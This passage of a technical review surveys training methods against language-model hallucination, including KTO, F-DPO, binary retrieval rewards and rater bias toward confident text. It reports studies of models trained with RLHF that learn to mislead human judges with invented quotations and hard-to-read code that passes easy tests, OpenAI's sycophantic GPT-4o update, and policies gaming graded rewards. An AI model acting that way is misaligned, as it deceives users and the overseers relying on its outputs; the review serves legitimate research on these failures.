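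| Best of 16 | 82% | 38% | 16 |
| Best of 64 | 87% | 55% | 64 |

The 41% reduction applies only when the trained policy always picks the most probable token. With random sampling, which many chatbots use to vary their answers, the reduction was 14%, measured against InstructBLIP without random sampling. These percentages are based on word counts, whereas the RLHF-V figures are based on the number of answers with any error, so comparing them doesn't show which method works better.

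Training takes more compute than best-of-n at the start but less for each request. Fine-grained DPO trained on 12,800 descriptions up to five times each, for a total of up to 64,000 training passes. Best-of-64 generates 64,000 descriptions in 1,000 requests. Even if a training pass takes several times as much compute as generating a description, training uses less compute overall after a few thousand requests. Gunjal and colleagues themselves call best-of-n too slow for real use.

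Best-of-n has the advantage that its reward model can also choose among other models' answers. Choosing the best of 16 samples raised the share of accurate words from 80.5% to 83.4% for LLaVA and from 47.6% to 70.7% for mPLUG-OWL, both open image models. The paper's abstract reports a 57% reduction in hallucination for mPLUG-OWL, but these figures imply 44%.

The researchers also tried treating analysis as an error. The share of accurate words fell to 70%, slightly below the untrained model. They suspect this happened because InstructBLIP often ends a description with a subjective sentence. When training made that sentence less probable, the policy may have continued the description past the point where it could add accurate details.

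### KTO and unpaired yes/no labels

Many developers have only whole-answer labels, for instance from users who flag an answer as false. DPO can't use a flagged answer until someone supplies a better one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a loss that needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

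Let ρ now be ln(π/π₀) for a whole answer. The loss is

good answer: λ_D × [1 − σ(β(ρ − z₀))]

bad answer: λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − ρ))]

The reference point z₀ is an estimate of how far the policy has drifted overall from the starting model. A good answer lowers the loss only if its ρ rises relative to z₀. If the policy raises ρ through a crude general change, z₀ rises too and the loss barely falls. This pushes the policy to learn what distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

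The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping the ratio of λ_D × (number of good answers) to λ_U × (number of bad answers) between 1 and 1.5. With 900 clean answers, 100 hallucinated ones and λ_D at 1, λ_U should be between 6 and 9. They add that a higher weight on bad answers may suit tasks where avoiding harm matters most. Reducing hallucination could be one of these tasks, but a policy trained mainly to avoid bad answers might also abstain too often.

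KTO gives less weight to labels that strongly contradict what the policy has learned, whereas DPO gives them more. Suppose an annotator has approved an invented reference, and training on other labels has already made it much less probable, so that β(ρ − z₀) is −5. The factor that scales KTO's update towards the reference is then less than 0.01, compared with 0.25 at the start of training. For a DPO pair that the policy ranks wrongly by the same amount, the factor grows from 0.5 to 0.99. Isolated labelling mistakes therefore tend to have little effect under KTO, but so can a correct label that contradicts the general pattern. KTO doesn't protect against inventions that most annotators approve, because the wrong labels then form the general pattern.

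KTO matched or beat DPO in experiments on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it did so even after the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers. But GPT-4 judged the results on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness, and the other tests covered subjects such as mathematics and programming, so the experiments don't show that KTO reduces hallucination.

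Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for good/bad labels and DPO for preferences with little noise or contradiction. Careful corrections fit the second description. KTO also keeps the main weakness of whole-answer labels, because its loss makes the true sentences in a rejected answer less probable along with the false ones.

### Preferences that favour the false answer

An annotator can also prefer a false answer to a true one. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) give the example of an annotator who chooses a confident answer naming Sydney as Australia's capital over a plain "Canberra". DPO would then train the policy to favor the Sydney answer.

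F-DPO labels each answer true or false and swaps the preferred and rejected answers if only the rejected one is true. For every pair with one true and one false answer, it also changes the loss by subtracting a margin λ from the difference in log probability ratios before multiplying by β. The model then keeps learning from these pairs for much longer. With β at 0.1, for example, plain DPO gives a pair a weight of only 0.007 when that difference reaches 50. With λ at 100, the value the researchers used, the weight is still 0.993.

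The factuality labels came from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, not from people. It labelled the answers in an existing set of about 80,000 preference pairs, which people and models had judged. A language model also wrote false answers by adding plausible errors to true ones. The final dataset had 45,000 pairs.

| Model | Before training | Plain DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
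| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

The figures are hallucination rates, meaning the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality. Plain DPO raised the rate for five of the seven models. F-DPO produced a lower rate than plain DPO for every model, but it still raised Gemma-2-2B's rate above its level before training, despite the abstract's claim of consistent improvement over the base models.

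Swapping the wrongly ordered pairs alone improved plain DPO on all five models the researchers tested this way. For Qwen2-7B, the rate fell from 23.8% to 17.6%. This is probably the most useful result for a project with human preferences, because it suggests checking existing pairs for truth before paying for new ones.

The size of the gains is less certain, because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results. If it labels a false claim as true, F-DPO can train a model to repeat the claim, and GPT-4o-mini can then mark it as correct. Chaduvula and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between its judgments and people's on a sample. They also tested Qwen2.5-14B on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, where scoring doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO and fell to 47.2% with plain DPO, so at least some of the improvement is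 real.

Other variants apply the factual signal differently. According to Chaduvula and colleagues, Mask-DPO uses finer labels to reduce the influence of hallucinated content within an answer, which should protect the true sentences around it. FactTune ranks answers by a factuality score before training on them. F-DPO is simpler than Mask-DPO, but its true/false label covers the whole answer, so it shares KTO's weakness.

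### Pairs that go out of date

In standard DPO, the starting model writes the answers, annotators judge them once, and the pairs stay fixed while the policy changes during training. If the policy's answers stop naming Ada Lorne but start giving the Harwick Bridge four lanes, the old pairs contain no example of the new error, so the loss can keep falling while the error spreads. In RLHF, the reward model would at least score the new answer, though not always correctly.

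Gunjal and colleagues similarly suggest that best-of-64 outperformed fine-grained DPO because best-of-n can choose among any answers the model produces, whereas their DPO variant learns only from the answers in the training set. They did only one round of labelling and training, and noticed that the resulting descriptions were somewhat more generic and perhaps less precise.

Preference pairs based on a different model's answers may not cover the mistakes of the model being trained. When Yu, Yao and colleagues used their corrections of Muffin's answers to train LLaVA, the share of answers with hallucinations fell by only 5.9% in relative terms. For Muffin, the fall after VQAv2 training was 15%. The two models differ in other ways, but LLaVA probably makes different mistakes that the annotators never saw.

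Rafailov and colleagues suggest that developers who reuse public preference data first fine-tune the starting model on the preferred answers, so that it writes more like the model that produced the pairs. This reduces the initial mismatch between the model and the data, but the model still moves away from the data later in training. The fine-tuning may also teach the model false statements, as with Li and colleagues' models.

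A more direct remedy is to collect labels on new answers from the trained policy and train again. At Wu and colleagues' price, another 1,400 corrections would cost about $2,300, and training RLHF-V took less than an hour on eight processors. Paying annotators is therefore likely to be the main cost of each round. A reward model could label the new answers more cheaply, but the developer would then be training on the reward model's mistakes again.

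## False answers that human raters approve

A false answer that most raters like can earn more reward than the true one, and training then makes it more common. Having people label the policy's new answers doesn't help if they approve the same false answers in every round.

### Truth, approval and predicted reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and how the reward model scores it. Suppose the policy falsely names Ada Lorne as the designer of the Harwick Bridge. A rater who doesn't open the source may approve the answer. A reward model trained on many such ratings may then score it highly, even if one careful rater rejected it.

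Training uses only the reward model's score. A developer who reads a few answers will notice if the reward model makes mistakes that people wouldn't make, such as giving high scores to gibberish, but may miss mistakes it has learned from people, because the developer may make them too.

The earlier example with two possible answers shows what this does to a policy. The false answer starts with a probability of 0.6 and the true one with 0.4, and β is 0.5. Suppose the policy states the false answer confidently and hedges the true one, and the reward is the share of raters who approve, 0.7 for the false answer and 0.5 for the true one. The weights are then

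false answer: 0.6 × e^(0.7/0.5) ≈ 2.43

true answer: 0.4 × e^(0.5/0.5) ≈ 1.09

and the true answer's probability falls from 0.40 to 1.09/3.52, or about 0.31. Training has increased hallucination. Average approval has meanwhile risen from 62% to 64%, so a developer who checked the result by asking more raters would record a small improvement.

A smaller β would lower the true answer's probability further. If the policy had stated that answer plainly and 90% of raters had approved it, its probability would have risen to 0.50. The same raters can therefore reduce or increase hallucination, depending on how the policy words the true answer.

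### What crowdworkers miss in confident text

Those approval rates are invented, but Hosking and colleagues measured a bias of this kind. They gave models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table gives the share of answers that each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

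| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every answer the crowdworkers marked was wrong, they caught only about a fifth of the faulty answers when the model had no instruction about tone, and less than a tenth of the faulty assertive answers. They also marked errors most often in the cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

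The researchers' sample had 300 answers, about 60 for each of five styles, so the difference between their figures of 12.5% and 24.6% could be partly due to chance. They also acknowledge that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased. But the crowdworkers found far fewer errors than the researchers in every style.

The crowdworkers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read both answers and check them for every kind of fault, so they can't have looked up many facts.

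A different group of crowdworkers scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered this score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. The regression relied on the crowdworkers' error labels, so it may understate how much people mind errors that they notice. Whether raters overlook errors or forgive them, a reward model trained on their scores will learn to penalize refusals more than wrong answers, which encourages the policy to guess.

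Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but better answers may also strike people as more assertive, so the correlation doesn't measure the bias. The instructed answers are better evidence, since raters gave the cautious ones the lowest scores. But the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters dislike refusals whatever their tone.

Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models whose answers raters scored equally highly. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. The models differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that RLHF caused the difference in assertiveness.

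### Raters and expressed uncertainty

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that annotators in four public preference datasets tended to reject hedged answers but had no special liking for confident ones. Expressions of uncertainty, such as "I think", appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain", were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95%, against 2.72% of the chosen ones). In direct comparisons, annotators chose uncertain texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones.

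Hedged answers may deserve some of their lower ratings. When the same researchers had nine models answer multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers with expressions of certainty were right, compared with 32% of those with expressions of uncertainty. Hedged texts in the preference data may also have been worse in substance.

A reward model trained on the four datasets seems to have turned the annotators' slight bias against hedging into a much stronger one. The researchers had it score the openings of possible answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.9 between plain and uncertain openings implies that people would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. However, the openings were fragments such as "I think it's", with no capital named, and the reward model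 may score fragments oddly.

Later work found the same bias with complete answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) added confidence scores to answers and found that reward models rated answers higher when the stated confidence was high, whether people had originally chosen or rejected them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including one that led a standard ranking. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the researchers put that phrase before the correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

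Fein and colleagues also reduced the bias without collecting new preferences. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, before it calculates the score. The researchers averaged these lists over hedged answers and over direct answers with the same content. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that represents hedging. They then removed that direction,

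h_new = h − (p · h) p

and let the reward model calculate the score from what was left. Afterwards, the reward models favoured direct wording on questions where they had ranked the right answer above the wrong one, and hedged wording where they had ranked them wrongly. This is better than a flat bonus for hedging, which could produce more answers like InstructGPT's about the cannonball.

Hedges help people when they mark wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges placed on exactly the turns where a model was wrong. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. When the hedges instead depended on the model's own uncertainty, about three in ten landed on correct turns. Acceptance of those turns fell from 87% to 49%, and the overall effects weren't statistically significant. A policy therefore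 has to learn when to hedge, which it can't learn from raters who don't know which answers are wrong.

Readers tend to assume that a model is sure when its answer contains no hedge. *Relying on the Unreliable* describes a trivia game in which participants saw only the beginning of an answer and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. A policy that merely stops hedging will therefore make its guesses more persuasive.

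### Training that made false answers more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes people worse at spotting a model's errors. In one task, a model fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, then argue for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO on one of two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of such arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs and received a reward when a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

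People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code. They earned more money for correct judgments. The gain in approval is in percentage points. The false-answer columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

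| Task and reward | Gain in approval | False answers approved, before | False answers approved, after | All judgments wrong, before | All judgments wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

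Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the readers judged its answers less accurately than chance. The readers used the full three minutes both before and after the training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so neither group was trying less hard.

Some of the trained model's arguments contained hallucinations in the strict sense. On a question about moving funds to open-access journals, the untrained model defended the wrong answer with loose reasoning about publishers' revenue. The trained model defended the same answer with invented quotations full of economic figures, and the rater agreed, citing those figures. Both models invented evidence, but the untrained model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, which made them easier to reject.

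In the programming task, the model's wrong programs were harder to read after training and more likely to pass simple tests. One of the trained model's programs passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. But the rater's own tests revealed only the untrained model's error.

### Objections and a failed replication

People had three minutes for the reading task, but a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Wen and colleagues reply that much crowdsourced feedback comes from people who spend about a minute on an answer. That is a fair defence if the experiment is meant to model quick ratings, but it doesn't apply to studies like that of Wu and colleagues, whose annotators had a few short passages and about six minutes.

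The models were also small, even for 2024. A stronger model could have earned approval by finding more correct answers, but it could also have written better arguments for wrong ones. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

In the programming task, the reward came from tests, not people. It was a reasonable stand-in for human judgments because its correlation with them was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two people. But the policy could earn the reward by passing only two easy tests. A developer could make the reward harder to earn by adding tests.

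When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and the rate of false approvals rose much less. This suggests that the problem was the flawed rewards rather than reinforcement learning itself. But in the reading task, the correctness reward did not depend on the argument, so it did not train the model to argue well, even for correct answers. Readers often found its explanations unconvincing and chose "unsure".

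The most serious objection comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the original code and found that the training program had cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what remained. The reward models were given only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without any of the passage. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognize it, so making the argument more plausible was almost the only way to increase the reward.

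Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward, in which reward rose while accuracy didn't. They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the new model but again left out the text missing from the original setup, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as reward rose. Access to the full passage made a large difference, but the change of model or the reasoning step must also have mattered.

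The replication covered one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study, so it doesn't show whether people would still have approved more false answers after the repairs. It also doesn't cast doubt on the original ratings, in which people approved more false answers after the models were trained. It does undermine the claim that this happens under ordinary RLHF. Wen and colleagues defended the missing passage as realistic, because human judges often can't check a long text either.

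That defence is somewhat persuasive for hallucination in particular. When a policy writes a biography from memory, the reward model usually has no source to check it against, and the policy may never have learned the facts. The faulty code created roughly these conditions. The original result is therefore a better guide to questions answered from memory than to summaries of a supplied text, even though the experiment was meant to resemble tasks of the second kind.

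### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. A flattering answer needn't contain a false statement, so this isn't strictly hallucination, but it also shows that people can approve of poor answers, here in a product with a very large number of users.

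OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had made several changes at once, including to the model's memory of past conversations, so its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said more simply that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

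The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of judgment. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, while some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It also disclosed that it had used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress, not to block a release, and promised to treat hallucination as a possible reason to block one in future.

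A user who asks whether a plan is good and then rates the answer has a stake in it, while a paid annotator reading the same conversation usually doesn't. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that paid raters may still favour answers that match their own beliefs, and that tired ones may default to the longer answer. It bases this on general psychology and doesn't measure either effect.

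### Helping raters to catch false answers

WebGPT and GopherCite showed raters the evidence, which addresses the most obvious cause of false approvals. But Wen and colleagues' readers had the passage but not the time to read it, and the trained model sometimes quoted real fragments that seemed to support a wrong answer. A source is most useful when it is short or someone has marked the relevant sentence. A program can at least check whether each quotation appears word for word in the source, which would expose the invented quotations about open-access journals.

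The reward model needs the evidence too. Chandna and colleagues' gain in accuracy is encouraging, but they changed too many things at once to attribute the gain to the passage alone.

Giving raters more time would plausibly help them catch false answers, but this is largely untested. The correct answers to the reading questions came from the votes of three to five people without a time limit, so people can evidently answer them. But Wen and colleagues gave everyone on a task the same limit, and nobody has repeated their study with a longer one. Allowing 15 minutes instead of three would cost about five times as much at the same hourly pay.

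**Experts.** In answers written with no instruction about tone, Hosking and colleagues found nearly five times as many factual errors as their crowdworkers did. The researchers probably also took more time and cared more about the result, so their expertise may explain only part of the difference. Wen and colleagues' programmers were competent and had ten minutes per program, yet they approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. Experts who rely on a few quick tests can miss the same errors as non-experts.

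**Separate factuality labels.** A developer can ask raters about truth separately and give that label its own weight w in the reward:

reward = w × (share who judge it true) + (1 − w) × (share who approve it overall)

Separate factuality labels protect a policy only if raters check the facts. In the two-answer example, the false answer leads by 0.2 on overall approval. If the factuality labels were perfect, any w above 1/6 would put the true answer ahead. But if raters label 95% of true answers as true and also 91% of confident false ones, which is about how often Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed errors in assertive text, the true answer leads by only 0.04 on factuality, and w has to exceed 0.83.

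Asking raters to mark errors first may also make their overall scores reflect those errors better. In Hosking and colleagues' study, scores from people who had just marked errors were more closely related to those errors than scores from people who hadn't. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because the same people gave both the marks and the scores and may have wanted to be consistent.

**Model-written critiques.** Another language model can read the answer first and write a critique of its possible errors for the rater. In the bridge example, the critique might cite the sentence in the source that names Tom Reyes. The rater can check this in seconds, even without time to read the whole source. An unreliable critique can still be useful if the rater can check it quickly.

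Saunders and colleagues (2022) developed critiques of this kind, as did McAleese and colleagues (2024), who used them to help people find bugs in code. Wen and colleagues point out that Saunders and colleagues tested theirs on subtle, misleading errors, which most work on helping raters hasn't done. That test is the relevant one here because raters need the most help with errors that training has made convincing.

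Critiques can also mislead raters. If a critic raised as many doubtful objections as GPT-5 did on RAGTruth, raters would waste time checking true sentences and might start to ignore every critique. If the critic misses an error, raters may take the lack of an objection as a sign that the answer is sound. A developer can measure both problems by planting known errors in some answers and comparing raters who see critiques with raters who don't.

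## Automatic judges trained on or checked against human labels

A critique can help a rater judge one answer, but reinforcement learning needs a judgment of every answer the policy writes during training. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) counts the checks in a small training run. The run updates the policy 100 times, and before each update the policy answers three questions 16 times each. At five sentences per answer, that makes 24,000 sentences to check.

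*ANAH* (Ji, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a sentence-by-sentence check typically takes an annotator 20 minutes per answer. Checking the 4,800 answers in the small run this way would take 1,600 hours and cost about $26,000 at the $16.50 an hour that Wu and colleagues paid. The delay would be a bigger problem than the price, because each update needs scores for answers that the current policy has just written. Even with 48 annotators working at once, each update would have to wait 20 minutes for its scores, which adds up to 33 hours over the whole run. Fan and colleagues finished runs of 100 updates in under two hours on average.

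Developers therefore use automatic judges, which are models or programs that label answers in place of people, such as a reward model trained on preferences. Most of the judges below also look up evidence, so they don't rely on a claim's wording alone to detect that it is false.

### From an answer to a reward

A language model first splits the three-sentence answer about the Harwick Bridge into claims that make sense on their own, so "Ada Lorne designed it" becomes "Ada Lorne designed the Harwick Bridge". A search program then finds passages that share words with each claim. A model labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not covered by the passages, and a formula turns these labels into a reward.

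Mistakes carry over from one step to the next. If the splitting step leaves the pronoun "it" in the claim about Lorne, the search may return pages about her other work. If the search returns a page about a different Harwick Bridge, the model can read it correctly and still give the wrong label.

The reward also depends on how it is calculated from the labels, even when every label is right. The passages support two of the three claims, so a reward equal to the share of supported claims would be 0.67. A rule that accepts only fully supported answers would give 0. A third option is to reward each claim separately.

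### A reward only for flawless answers

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) argue for the strict rule. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward (binary RAR) is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The verifier, the open model Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with eight passages at once instead of splitting it into claims. This made judging two to four times faster than checking claims one by one.

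The training requests came from real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots. For each request, a program searched Google in advance, using an existing answer as the query, and saved up to ten pages. Searching in advance saves time, but the pages may not cover a claim that appears only in the policy's new answer.

The case against a graded score is that a policy can raise it without correcting any false claims. An answer with nine true claims and one false one scores 0.9, and adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises that to 0.95. The policy can also replace details with vague statements that are trivially true. Under the strict rule, neither change helps while the false claim remains.

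A weakness of the strict rule is that each extra claim makes an answer less likely to earn the reward. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being true, an answer with five claims earns the reward 77% of the time, one with ten 60%, and one with thirty 21%. The policy can therefore earn more reward by writing less. Only the KL penalty counteracts this. In one comparison, when Chen and colleagues set the penalty's weight to 0.001, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers, and raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this. Their main 8-billion-parameter model nevertheless used 0.001, so the safe value probably depends on the model.

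Like any label that marks only hallucination, the strict rule never penalizes abstaining, but the KL penalty helps here too. At the RLHF optimum, two answers with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model, so a right answer that was much more likely than "I don't know" remains more likely.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The long answers are biographies and descriptions of other topics that users asked about. The short answers are to PopQA, a set of factual questions, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares the quality of answers to ordinary requests.

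| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| SFT on the most factual answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by factuality | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, general quality score | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
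| Reinforcement learning, binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

On long answers, binary RAR was only about three points better than the graded score. It had a clearer advantage on short answers and in preserving the quality of ordinary ones. GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it checked the long answers, so the verifier used in training was not also used to evaluate the results. HARPO used its reward model for both.

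The policy left out mostly false claims. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). The reported rates, converted to outcomes per 100 questions, imply that it learned to abstain on short questions.

| Questions | Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | None | 20 | 71 | 8 |
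| PopQA | Binary RAR | 18 | 27 | 55 |
| GPQA | None | 49 | 50 | 1 |
| GPQA | Binary RAR | 44 | 28 | 28 |

On PopQA, the policy gave about two fewer right answers and 44 fewer wrong ones after training. The tradeoff was worse on GPQA, with about five fewer right answers and 22 fewer wrong ones. When the instructions required an answer to every question, accuracy on both sets was slightly higher than before training, so training hadn't erased the facts.

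The evidence that binary RAR preserves other skills is a little weaker than it looks, because the researchers stopped training if the score on any skill test fell by more than 10%, then reported scores on the same tests. That rule also seems inconsistent with the 23% fall on AlpacaEval in the run that used the graded score, so it may not have been applied equally to both runs.

Besides using a 0/1 scale, binary RAR differs from the graded score because it is based on the whole answer and penalizes only contradictions. The most useful comparison kept the same verifier but had it rate factuality from 0 to 10. The policy then learned the styles that the verifier tended to rate highly. This result supports the 0/1 scale itself, at least for a verifier with such biases.

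### A policy that checks its own claims

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) presents RLFH, a method in which the model being trained is also the judge. It answers a question, splits its answer into claims, and compares each claim with passages from Wikipedia. The passages make this self-judging less circular because they can supply facts the model doesn't recall. For example, a model that can't recall who designed the Harwick Bridge may still detect its error by reading "designed by Tom Reyes" in a passage.

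The policy gives each claim one of five labels: correct, correct but hedged, vague, wrong but hedged, or wrong. "Vague" means that the passages don't settle the matter. It also rates from 1 to 5 how informative the claim is as part of the answer. Two rewards follow:

truth reward for a claim = a × f(label) × |g(informativeness)|

information reward for a sentence = b × log(μ + max(ε, sum of g(informativeness) over its claims))

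The weights a and b balance the two rewards. The function f is positive for correct claims and negative for false or unverifiable ones, and g converts the ratings into numbers, so getting the designer wrong lowers the reward more than getting a minor detail wrong. The second reward discourages empty answers. Because of the logarithm, it grows more slowly with each added fact, and the constants μ and ε set its minimum. A program finds where each claim appears in the answer and assigns the truth reward to the claim's last token. PPO then uses the rewards to update the model.

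The researchers trained on 10,000 questions and used a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, to measure the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. Across three test sets, the average share rose from 63.9% to 68.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.8% to 66.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Some of this gain came from declining harder requests. Qwen2.5-7B answered 73% of biography requests before training and 59% afterwards.

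With Llama, one combined reward per answer produced an average of 64.7%, a reward per sentence 66.9%, and a reward per claim 68.6%. These results agree with the experiments on sentence rewards. They don't contradict the success of binary RAR, because Chen and colleagues compared ways of scoring a whole answer and didn't test rewards for individual claims.

Using the policy as its own judge made little difference. Llama did slightly better with itself as judge than with any of three fixed models (68.6% versus 66.3% to 67.9%), and Qwen did equally well whether the judge was itself or a frozen copy of itself. The researchers still warn that a policy could state something false and then approve it, with no person able to notice.

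Fan and colleagues similarly worry that a separate judge may lack the same facts as the policy if both learned from similar text. Their alternative, CorVer, uses a very small model to pick out a sentence's subject and object and a program to count how often their words occur near each other in Wikipedia, instead of asking a language model whether the sentence is true.

| Times found together | Reward for the sentence |
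|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 to 4 | −0.1 |
| 5 to 19 | 0 |
| 20 or more | +0.1 |

In a manual audit of 700 sentences, those with higher counts were more often correct: 24% of sentences with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of at least 20. However, 19% of the sentences in the high-count group were still false. The count also doesn't reflect how the subject and object are related, so "Tom Reyes demolished the Harwick Bridge" would receive the same reward as "Tom Reyes designed the Harwick Bridge".

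CorVer adds a reward for matching a known correct final answer, which limits the damage from misleading counts. It raised accuracy for all six tested models on all five sets of short factual questions. On two Qwen3 models, it beat the closest rival, which also rewards correct final answers, by an average of 3.5 percentage points and took less than a fifth of the time. The reasoning before the answer improved much less. In a small Llama model's reasoning, the share of supported claims rose from 83.7% to 85.0%.

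Fan and colleagues also retrained RLFH on their questions. Training took about ten times as long as with CorVer and left three of four models less accurate than before. The scoring gave no credit for abstaining, and RLFH was designed for longer answers, so this isn't a fair test of whether RLFH reduces hallucination.

### Replacing people's labels for images

Jing and Du (2024), in *FGAIF*, follow Wu and colleagues' method for sentence-level rewards but use models instead of people to label the errors. ChatGPT splits a description of an image into claims about which objects are present, what they look like and how they relate to each other. LLaVA 1.5, a model that reads images, then judges whether each claim matches the image. Jing and Du use these labels to train three reward models, one for errors in each kind of claim.

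LLaVA 1.5 also hallucinates. Jing and Du argue that it is less likely to make an error when answering a short question about a single claim than when writing a long description. That is plausible, but the judge and the policy could still misread an image in the same way.

On MMHal-Bench, a test of answers about images, 36% of the answers from Jing and Du's model contained a hallucination, compared with 68% for LLaVA-RLHF, a model of the same size trained on human preferences. The two models differed in both who made the labels and how detailed the labels were. When Jing and Du used one overall reward model, still trained on machine-made labels, the rate was 60%, so most of the advantage seems to come from the more detailed labels. The experiment doesn't show whether equally detailed human labels would have worked better.

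The paper says its model beat LLaVA-RLHF on every measure, but the model was slightly less accurate (79.6% against 80.7%) on the hardest part of POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in an image.

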